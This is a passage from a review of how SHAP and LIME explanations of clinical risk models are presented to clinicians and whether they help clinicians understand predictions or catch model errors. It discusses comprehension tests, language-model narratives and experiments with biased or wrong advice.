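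A language model can also add context that SHAP lacks. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* gave one the ranked SHAP values along with averages for the whole patient group and the thresholds that separate low from high risk, so the text can show whether a patient's number of recent visits is unusual. In *NEURON* (2026), clinical narratives scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP output alone. The features mentioned in the narratives carried about 94% of the total SHAP attribution, so little was left out, but this figure doesn't measure whether the narratives added false information.

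In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP and a language model increased their trust in predictions about heart rhythm. But a fluent report could increase trust whether or not it was accurate, so clinicians' approval doesn't settle what to show them. In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the added value of giving language models risk estimates and SHAP values as still uncertain.

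The main danger is that the text supplies causes. These sentences could all appear in a summary of the invented patient's explanation:

| Sentence | Do the SHAP values support it? |
|---|---|
| "High lactate raised the predicted risk by 17 points compared with the ward average." | Yes |
| "The lactate is high because the tissues are short of oxygen." | No. It may be true, but the model has no information on the cause |
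| "Bringing the lactate down will reduce the risk of deterioration." | No. This is a claim about treatment |
| "There is no sign of infection." | No. The model has no feature for infection |
| "The patient is clearly deteriorating." | No. The model predicts a 40% risk |

The last four are hard to spot because they sound like something a colleague might say on a ward round. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) warns that language models can produce plausible justifications with no basis in the predictive model, drawing on associations from their training text instead of the data.

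The narrative format itself encourages readers to mistake statements about the model for statements about the patient. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes such narratives as structured stories that include cause-and-effect relationships between the features and the decision. "High lactate raised the predicted risk" is legitimate because it is about the model, but a small change of wording can turn it into a claim about the patient's body. Some proposals invite that change. For example, the anaesthesia review recommends that the text specify "what adjustments follow" from the features behind a high risk, which SHAP values can't determine.

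Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on SHAP explanations of unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, so their evidence isn't clinical. Particular feature values triggered plausible but false statements from the models. Those values were more common in some social groups, which therefore received less accurate explanations. When the researchers disclosed attributes such as sex, age or race, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Withholding the attributes mostly removed this second problem, but that often isn't an option in medicine, where an explanation may make no sense without the patient's age or sex.

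Developers can check for some errors automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one program extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative, compares them with the SHAP table and reports mismatches for correction. This would catch a summary that said high lactate lowered the risk. It would pass all five sentences in the table above, because none of them gets a rank, sign or value wrong. The check doesn't cover assumptions that a narrative adds, which *How good is my story?* (2024) treats separately from the narrative's match with the SHAP table.

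Finding unsupported causes requires different questions. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), which concerns data from personal sensors, provides a usable list, with questions such as whether the text presents a correlation as a cause, introduces a mechanism that nobody observed, treats missing evidence as normal, or states a guess as established. A hospital could have clinicians apply these questions to a sample of summaries before release and again after every change to the language model.

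Instructions to the language model help to some extent, but the model may not follow them. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* describes a surgical pain tool whose language model was given only the predicted probabilities and SHAP contributions and told not to add diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal inferences. The anaesthesia review also recommends recording which SHAP values and other sources each statement is based on, so that an auditor can trace it.

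A fixed template is safer for a short summary because the software that fills it in can't add a cause that nobody wrote into it. The clinical sentence for the invented patient needs only the predicted risk, the baseline, and the name, value, time and normal range of each main feature, all of which ordinary software can insert.

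## Testing what clinicians understand

A clinician can like a display, find it clear and still misread it. Most studies can't detect this, because they ask clinicians how well they understood instead of asking questions with right and wrong answers. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, for example, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven items and generally found them understandable. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (2025) reviewed 22 studies of health professionals' views, and 17 of them were purely qualitative. Many developers don't ask clinicians at all. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* acknowledges that people can misinterpret SHAP without training, and that clinicians' understanding of it was not evaluated.

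### Five levels of comprehension

A doctor who can say which bar is longest may still not know what the bar means. The table below separates five levels of comprehension, with a test question for each. The questions are about the invented patient's SHAP chart, which shows a 10% baseline, +17 points for lactate, +9 for breathing, +4 for age and a predicted risk of 40%.

| Level | Question | Right answer | Likely mistake |
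|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the bars | Which feature raised the predicted risk most, and by how much? | Lactate, by 17 percentage points | "Lactate, because it is the most abnormal result" |
| Knowing the comparison | The bars start from 10%. Whose risk is that? | It is the average prediction for the reference group | "A healthy person's", or "this patient's risk on admission" |
| Predicting a change | The lactate result belonged to someone else, and this patient's true value is typical of the ward. What will the model predict now? | The chart doesn't show this. Running the model again gives about 18% | "23%, because 40 − 17 = 23" |
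| Not reading a cause | A drug would clear lactate from the blood. Would it make the patient less likely to deteriorate? | The chart doesn't show this | "Yes, by about 17 points" |
| Recognising a fault | The lactate result dates from yesterday, before treatment. Can you rely on the 40%? | No. More than half of the gap from the baseline rests on an old result, so repeat the test | "Yes, high lactate is a convincing reason" |

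As the earlier calculation showed, replacing the lactate value lowers the prediction by 22 points, although lactate's bar is only 17 points long. The replacement removes all of lactate's joint effects with breathing and age, while the bar includes only a share of them. The mistake about predicting a change is easy to make because the bars add up to the 30-point gap, so a reader may assume that removing one lowers the prediction by its length.

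A LIME chart needs a different question about the comparison, because its bars are based on comparisons among altered copies of the patient's data rather than on a baseline.

Researchers often explain in their papers how to interpret their charts correctly. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, for example, states that SHAP values are relative to the model's baseline and warns against interpreting them causally. A comprehension test would show whether the people who use the charts understand this.

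Most doctors could answer the question about the longest bar without looking at the chart, because high lactate is a well-known warning sign. A good test would include patients whose longest bar is unexpected, such as age in someone with a high lactate. It could also give a second group of clinicians the same results and prediction without the chart. Every question should offer "the chart doesn't show this" as a possible answer, because including it only where it is correct would reveal the answer.

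Results should be reported separately for each level, since a total score can hide a dangerous misunderstanding. If eight of ten questions were about reading bars and two were about causes, a clinician who mistook every bar for a treatment target could still score 80%.

### A near-perfect score on a sepsis tool

The most favourable result comes from a test of the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a tool for diagnosing sepsis and predicting its course. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* describes it as a random forest that uses up to 22 patient measurements to produce a probability of sepsis and one of four risk categories. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed the tool's screen to 15 nurses and 15 "providers", an American term for doctors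 and other staff who diagnose and prescribe. The clinicians saw cases from real patients, with and without SHAP values.

Each of the 30 clinicians completed eight assessments. They interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of the 240 assessments (98%) and reported in all 240 that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result. All 30 preferred the screen with SHAP.

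The main outcome was clinicians' ability to interpret SHAP values correctly, but the abstract doesn't include the wording of the questions. It describes the values as "individualized variable importance scores", so the clinicians probably had to read the bars, saying which measurements mattered most for a patient and perhaps in which direction. The abstract mentions no questions about the baseline, the effect of a changed result, causes or faults. The 98% is therefore good evidence that clinicians can read this display, but it can't be taken as a score for the other levels of understanding.

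The study also shows why self-reports are a poor substitute for a test. Clinicians misinterpreted the values in five assessments but reported in every one that the explanation had improved their understanding.

The 240 answers came from only 30 people. The five errors could have come from five clinicians who each made one, or from one who misread most of the charts. The reported confidence interval, 95% to 99%, is about what a standard formula gives for 240 independent answers, so it is probably too narrow.

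At least some of the researchers had ties to Prenosis, the Chicago company that makes the tool. MedCity News' *FDA Grants Its First-Ever Clearance for Sepsis Detection AI* (2024) described the tool as the first AI diagnostic for sepsis cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Becker's Hospital Review's *rethinking sepsis diagnosis with biology driven insight* identifies Greg Watson, the first author of the comprehension study, as a senior machine learning scientist at Prenosis. An earlier paper about the tool, *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, lists three of his co-authors under the same affiliation as him, so they probably worked there too.

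These ties don't invalidate the answers, but they are a reason for an independent team to choose the cases and questions next time. The result may already be getting more credit than it deserves. According to the paper that describes the tool's inputs, researchers have "separately validated" the clinical interpretability of its SHAP values. If that refers to this study, a hospital could wrongly conclude that clinicians had been tested on everything they need to understand about the chart and had passed.

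For a harder test, researchers could omit lactate, one of the tool's ten optional measurements, for some patients and see whether clinicians notice that the prediction was made without it.

### The UK regulator's workshops

Clinicians had more trouble with explanations in a working group convened by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. The group discussed three models that predicted heart attack risk from 22 features. The data described 10,000 synthetic patients generated to resemble people in British primary care records.

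The data scientists used LIME to explain a neural network's predictions for two of these patients, running it 20 times on each to get consistent explanations. They found the charts simple, but the clinicians didn't, even though the group had received a short tutorial. The clinicians could see what each feature contributed, but said it would take a long time to work out how a combination of features made a patient high-risk.

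A better layout might not have solved this. The clinicians were looking for the effects of combinations of features, which the chart didn't show because LIME's linear model has no term for them.

The network classed both patients as high-risk with 97% confidence, and it was wrong about one of them. For that patient, the explanation listed age over 75, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), kidney disease, stroke and a weight above 91.8 kg. Alattal and colleagues call these clinically valid reasons, so even a clinician who understood the chart perfectly would have found no sign of a fault in it. The network's track record was a better warning, because only 43% of the patients it labelled high-risk actually were.

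Experts can also mistakenly read explanations as causal. Alattal and colleagues looked at a counterfactual chart showing what would have to change for a random forest to move a patient from high to low risk. They write that this would involve removing the patient's angina, type 2 diabetes and erectile dysfunction, "particularly focusing on treating" them. But the chart shows only how the model's prediction would change if the record didn't include those conditions. Erectile dysfunction can be an early sign of diseased arteries, and treating the symptom wouldn't repair them.

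### How developers and clinicians differ

Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, used a model with three features to predict poor quality of life in people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. They invited 28 health professionals at a Dublin clinic to review a SHAP force plot in a survey, and eight responded. Although the model used only three features, the replies showed some uncertainty about how to understand and justify the explanations.

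The researchers then replaced the force plot with a bar chart and described each feature's effect in words. They also changed "decreasing the probability" to "being associated with a lower risk", which is less likely to suggest a cause. Because the survey mostly collected opinions, it can't show which part of the force plot people had misread.

Part of the problem may be that developers and clinicians want different things from an explanation. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, studied 112 developers and clinicians who were designing a decision support system together. The developers wanted to make the model interpretable, while the clinicians wanted its explanations to be clinically plausible. The two groups also differed in whether they looked for the truth in the data, as developers did,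 or in the patient, as clinicians did.

This difference matters when someone marks a comprehension test. Asked why the invented patient is at high risk, a developer might answer that lactate adds 17 points, and an intensive care doctor might answer that the tissues are short of oxygen. The developer would be right about the model, but the doctor might also be right, because that answer is about the patient. Test writers should therefore make clear whether each question is about the model or the patient, and developers and doctors should both check the wording.

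People with technical training can misread these charts too. Kaur and colleagues reported in 2020 that data scientists often put too much trust in interpretability tools, including SHAP, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Developers who find a chart simple may just be used to seeing it, so they should take the same test as the clinicians.

### The pilot with eight clinicians

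Alattal and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight practising clinicians who had not attended the workshops. Each judged ten synthetic patients, first from the medical history alone, then after seeing the neural network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. The network had misclassified two of the ten.

| Patients | Network | Most clinicians, before seeing the network's output |
|---|---|---|
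| 4 high-risk | Right | Right |
| 1 high-risk | Wrong | Right |
| 4 low-risk | Right | Wrong |
| 1 low-risk | Wrong | Right |

The network was right about eight patients, and the majority of clinicians about six. The network and the majority disagreed on six patients, and in five of these cases the clinicians changed their diagnosis to match the network's. Diagnostic accuracy improved overall, mainly for low-risk patients, but in one case the clinicians replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. These figures imply that the majority corrected four errors and added one, which would raise its number of correct diagnoses from six to nine.

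The new error probably concerned the high-risk patient whom the network had labelled low-risk, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. Several clinicians had at first worried about that patient's diabetes, erectile dysfunction and slight excess weight. The network based its prediction mainly on the absence of angina, atrial fibrillation and kidney disease. Each absence is a sensible reason to expect a lower risk, so the explanation would have looked reasonable. The regulators saw the clinicians' change of mind as a sign of over-reliance.

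All eight clinicians said the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses, particularly when the explanations and predictions matched their clinical knowledge. Other studies have found less consistent effects on trust. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, cite a review of ten studies in which explanations increased clinicians' trust in five and had no significant effect in three. The other two found that trust could go up or down, depending on how complex and coherent the explanation was.

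Clinicians in the pilot saw the explanations, the prediction and the confidence figure together, so the effect of the explanations can't be separated from that of the other two. The pilot reported no comprehension score, so it is unclear whether the clinicians who changed their minds had understood the charts. It also included only two wrong predictions, too few to measure how often clinicians over-rely on a model. Measuring that requires larger experiments with more wrong predictions.

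### How people reason with the bars

A more detailed account of how people reason with attributions comes from students and online participants, not clinicians. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while guessing a model's predictions, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five features. All the students who saw signed bars came to use the same method. They roughly added up the bars on each side, often looking only at the longest, and chose the side with the larger total. Students who saw each feature's importance but not its direction used three methods, one of which ignored the features' values.

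Adding up the bars works well for this task because signed attributions sum exactly or approximately to the model's output. Counting the bars, as one student did, is less reliable. If the bars are +20, −3 and −4, most are negative but the total is positive. A correct total shows only that someone can read the bars.

The researchers then ran a larger study with 335 online participants. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback and then guessed the model's predictions for further cases. When the explanations were taken away, those who had practised with them still did better than people who had never seen any, although the details varied between datasets. This suggests that they had learned something about the model itself, which is closer to predicting a change than to reading bars.

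Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of each reasoning method to participants' answers. When the attribution group could see the bars, adding them up was the only method that matched their answers, except for people who seemed to be guessing at random. When the bars were hidden, only 32% to 65% of the group, depending on the dataset, still seemed to weigh the features this way. The rest went back to watching a few features they thought mattered.

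Another 165 people, a third of the 500 in total, had failed a simple comprehension check after the tutorial, so the researchers excluded them. Some probably weren't paying attention, and similar studies have excluded 24% and 29% of participants. But a hospital can't exclude staff who misread a chart, so a clinical study should report the scores of everyone who took the test.

### What brief training changes

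Brief training seems to help most with labels and units. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the axis of the SHAP chart at first confused several cardiovascular professionals, but a short explanation cleared this up and most then called the display intuitive. Alattal and colleagues likewise believe that a short overview before the pilot helped clinicians understand the explanations and feel satisfied with them.

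Neither study compared trained clinicians with untrained ones, so we don't know how much training helps. The workshop clinicians also received a tutorial but still found the LIME charts hard to read.

More practice may not help people read the bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues used their computer model to simulate people with different amounts of training. Extra practice cases improved the simulated guesses up to a point when no explanation was shown, but made no difference when signed bars were shown. The researchers present this as a hypothesis to test with real people. It seems plausible, because adding up bars takes little practice.

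None of these studies tested whether training stops clinicians from reading bars as causes or helps them recognise a fault. A short introduction may not be enough, because the cardiovascular professionals had one for every type of explanation and some still took the what-if scenarios as a guide to treatment. Almost no research has tested whether clinicians know the baseline or can predict a change.

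Training for these harder levels would probably need immediate feedback and worked examples in which the obvious answer, such as subtracting lactate's 17 points from 40%, is wrong. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to this training or a standard introduction, then test both groups on new patients immediately and a few months later. About half of the charts in the questions on faults should be sound, because if all were faulty, a clinician who distrusted every chart would get full marks.

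## Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A common argument for explanations is that a doctor who sees the reasons for a prediction will notice when it is wrong. To test this, researchers have to compare what clinicians decide with and without the explanation, both when the model's advice is right and when it is wrong. Comprehension tests and satisfaction surveys can't settle the question because they don't measure those decisions.

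### What the experiment needs

A test of whether explanations help clinicians catch errors has to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its study tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, the best strategy is to accept everything, so any display that makes people more likely to follow the advice will improve their accuracy.

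The researchers also have to decide at random who sees the explanation and show everyone else only the prediction. The UK regulator's pilot did neither.

Finally, they have to report results separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose a model's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians make the right decision exactly when they accept right advice or reject wrong advice. Suppose also that showing an explanation raises their acceptance of right advice from 90% to 95%, and of wrong advice from 60% to 70%.

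| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 14 |
| Errors caught (of 20) | 8 | 6 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 82 |

The explanation improves decisions on average, but only because clinicians have become more willing to accept any advice. They catch a quarter fewer of the model's errors. If a paper reported only the bottom row, readers would conclude that the explanation works without seeing this drop.

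Whether this is a good trade depends on the model:

change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

Here p, the share of advice that is right, is 0.8, so accuracy rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If a change in the hospital's patients reduces p to 0.6, the same behaviour lowers accuracy by 1 point. The gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice cancel out when p is two-thirds.

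It also matters how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the example, the explanation prevents four wrongful rejections and causes two wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if following wrong advice is more than twice as harmful as ignoring right advice. That could easily be the case when a model wrongly labels a deteriorating patient as low-risk.

It is also hard to tell whether a risk prediction is wrong, since a patient with a 40% risk will often stay well. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known fault, such as another patient's lactate result or a deliberately biased model. They should keep these faults fairly rare, since people who see an error in every other case may start to distrust everything.

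### Biased models for acute respiratory failure

In *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues reported an experiment with planted faults. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. For each patient with acute respiratory failure, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

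The clinicians judged two patients without a model, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They judged six more with a model's help, using a standard model's ratings for three and a deliberately biased model's ratings for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone.

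These were image explanations, not LIME or SHAP. Each was a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

| Model | Change from baseline, ratings only (95% CI) | Change from baseline, ratings with heatmap (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment can't rule out a useful benefit. But even at the top of that range, clinicians would still have been about 4 points less accurate than they were with no model.

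The heatmaps for the biased pneumonia model did contain a clue, because they highlighted signs of low bone density, which is common in old age but is not evidence of pneumonia. To use the clue, a clinician had to notice which area was highlighted, realise that it was irrelevant and then disregard the rating. A SHAP chart would have named age, which might have made the first step unnecessary. But it might also have made the fault harder to recognise, because pneumonia is more common in old people, so a long bar for age would have looked sensible.

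Other imaging experiments give mixed results. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, one group saw predictions of genetic conditions from photographs of faces, and another also saw which parts of the face had influenced the prediction. The tool had little effect on diagnostic performance, though participants found it useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning. If people value an explanation mainly because it agrees with them, it is unlikely to change their minds when they are wrong.

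*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports the most favourable result. The 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013), and the gain was unrelated to their experience. This is evidence that an explanation can improve decisions, but the study measured balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions. That average could rise even if the dermatologists caught fewer of the model's errors, as in the worked example.

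### Explanations that list features

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested an explanation closer to an attribution in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician handled five cases without a recommendation and 12 with one.

The researchers wrote the recommendations and made one in three wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had damaged the heart. They labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants would not generalise from one error to the other recommendations. Five experienced psychopharmacologists had scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and participants received the score of the drug they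 chose.

| Explanation | Average score, right recommendation | Average score, wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Empty ("based on patients' ICD-9 codes", a standard list of diagnoses) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The clinicians scored 0.357 unaided and 0.356 overall with recommendations, although someone who always followed the recommendation would have scored 0.667. The small benefit from correct recommendations was cancelled out by the harm from incorrect ones.

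When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians scored lowest with the feature list, and it was the only explanation with which they did significantly worse than they had unaided. The evidence against feature lists is weaker than this suggests, because the relevant comparison is with the same wrong recommendation and no explanation, and those two confidence intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345). It is clearer that none of the explanations brought the average back up to the unaided 0.357 when the recommendation was wrong.

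The clinicians could have caught the venlafaxine error from the case description, which mentioned the heart disease. Prescribing rules may have helped slightly because they gave clinicians something to check the drug against, whereas a feature list only repeats facts about the patient. The differences were small, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to their behaviour. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those not at all familiar. Yet participants with greater familiarity rated the recommendations as more useful, and were more confident and less accurate. In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the experiment, McCradden (2021) argues that helping clinicians recognise and reject wrong predictions is of the utmost importance,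 and that explainability may not live up to its promise.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an intensive care experiment with 86 doctors, could not test whether doctors caught errors. Nobody knows the best dose of fluid or vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for a given patient with sepsis, so the researchers had no right answer to score against. They measured only how far the prescriptions moved. Doctors who saw the AI's suggested dose prescribed fluid at a rate that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from the rate unaided doctors chose for the same patients. When doctors also saw a list of the five most important features, the difference was 85 ml an hour. For the vasopressor, the shift was the same with and without the list.

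The list may have been too simple to persuade anyone. It ranked features by how typical the patient's values were of the group the AI had assigned the patient to, which is not what SHAP calculates. Several doctors said the features did not seem physiologically plausible. The suggestion alone may also have influenced the doctors as much as they would allow.

The most direct test of SHAP-type explanations comes from outside medicine. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases with one of eight versions of Shapley values or with no explanation. The display combined the model's score, a bar chart and short written reasons, much as a hospital display might. Across 3,735 reviews, no version improved accuracy, but explanations consistently increased reviewers' confidence.

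Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, which provides fraud detection software. The company has little to gain from reporting that explanations don't help its customers' analysts, so the affiliation is less worrying than it would be if the result were favourable. The setting is a bigger limitation, because a fraud analyst sees only what is on the screen, while a doctor can also examine the patient. That may give doctors a better chance of catching an error, but it may also mean that explanations add less.

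### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis. The patient was a mannequin in a room with a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each case, the doctors chose doses, saw an AI recommendation and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerously high or low. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings.

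The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76). The figure rises to 92% if it includes those for which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations (about 44 of 152), so roughly two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe.

Error detection was far better here than in the experiments on respiratory failure and antidepressants, but probably not because of the explanations. The screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the top five features, and the researchers did not compare it with a screen that had none. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where half of the doctors looked. These doctors looked at recommendations more often when they were unsafe, but did not look more often at the explanations or back at the patient's chart or monitor.

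The most likely reason for the high detection rate is that the unsafe doses were obviously wrong. A doctor who has just settled on a moderate dose doesn't need a list of features to reject an extreme one. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of unsafe doses may have inflated the detection rate. A risk estimate of 40% that should have been 20% is much harder to spot, because few doctors have an exact figure of their own to compare it with.

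### Lay people, students and doctors

Explanations could affect experts and laypeople differently, because only someone with medical knowledge can tell a good reason from a bad one. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this with photographs of skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

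In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the AI's answer and confidence alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a large language model.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
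|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These real data show the same pattern as the worked example. The formats rank in the same order in every column, so those that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The written explanation did significantly more harm than the answer alone (in the statistical sense) when the AI was wrong. Its overall lead depends on the AI being right five times out of six. These figures imply that the written explanation would lower average accuracy, compared with the answer alone, if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

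The written explanations sometimes presented an ambiguous feature, such as a slightly uneven border, as if it clearly met the criteria for melanoma. They seldom invented signs that weren't in the photograph. A hospital that has a language model describe SHAP values should expect the same risk of overstatement with borderline laboratory results. Xu and colleagues note that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

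In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors named the condition in each photograph without a list of options. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed with any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted wrong advice.

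That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. If a doctor swaps one wrong diagnosis for the AI's different wrong diagnosis, accuracy stays the same even though the doctor has followed bad advice. The melanoma task had only two possible answers, so anyone who abandoned a correct answer lost accuracy.

A related measure has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right. The AI gave two wrong answers, so a doctor who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both and could be counted as deferential. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. The same goes for the comparison with 320 medical students on the same task, where more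 students than doctors were deferential. Expertise may well protect doctors, but testing this properly requires cases that most of them can diagnose unaided.

Two other findings are useful for designing a display. Doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI (correlations of 0.49 and 0.08), so written explanations might help them judge when to ask for help. Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after committing to their own, which made no difference to final accuracy. Seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of deferential doctors most with written explanations, by 19 points, although the measure's weakness applies here too. The researchers recommend having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer.

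### What most studies measure instead

Most research on explanations for clinicians can't show whether they help clinicians catch errors. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies of explanations in clinical decision support, more than 80% of which used post hoc methods such as SHAP. The overall findings concern trust and diagnostic confidence, which generally rose, and mental effort, which often rose too. Bergomi and colleagues warn that confidence may also rise when the advice is wrong. They and others call this the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations create unwarranted trust in the system.

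Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, rated studies on a ten-point quality checklist before including 62 of them in their review. The checklist covers the data, the model, the faithfulness of the explanation and the involvement of clinicians, but not clinicians' decisions, so a study could score ten out of ten without recording any of those decisions.

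Small samples are another obstacle. Studies in the survey by Gambetti and colleagues typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. If 25 clinicians each see two wrong predictions, the researchers have 50 chances to observe a caught error. In the worked example, the share of errors caught fell from 40% to 30%. By a standard formula, a study would need about 350 judgements of wrong advice with the explanation and another 350 without to detect that fall, and more if each clinician contributes several judgements.

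More experiments have tested how explanations affect decisions in medical imaging, but their quality is uneven. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the most rigorous, a randomised comparison that included LIME, had 118 non-expert participants.

### When an explanation can reveal an error

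The average effect of an explanation combines errors it could reveal with errors it could not. These faults could all affect the prediction for the invented patient, whose lactate is 4.1 mmol/L:

| Fault | What the SHAP chart shows | Could the chart reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone typed the lactate as 41 | A long bar for lactate beside a value that is hardly believable | Yes, if the display includes the value |
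| The lactate belongs to another patient | A long bar for lactate beside a believable value | Only if the clinician has reason to doubt the result |
| The model treats asthma as protective | A bar for asthma that lowers the risk | Yes, unless the clinician thinks of a reason for it |
| The model has no feature for this morning's operation | Nothing | No |
| The model gives lactate twice the weight it should | A long bar for lactate, as expected | No |

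An attribution is most useful when the clinician has information about an important feature that the model lacks. Suppose the patient had a seizure just before the blood test. Seizures can raise lactate sharply for a short time, so the result may be a poor guide to the risk of deterioration. A doctor who sees the chart, and not just "40%", can tell that the prediction depends mainly on a misleading lactate result, repeat the test and run the model again.

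When the model lacks a feature, an explanation could even make the error harder to catch. The doctor knows about the operation but sees three sensible reasons for the prediction, and may assume that it accounts for everything important. A list of the information the model lacks would help more here than any attribution.

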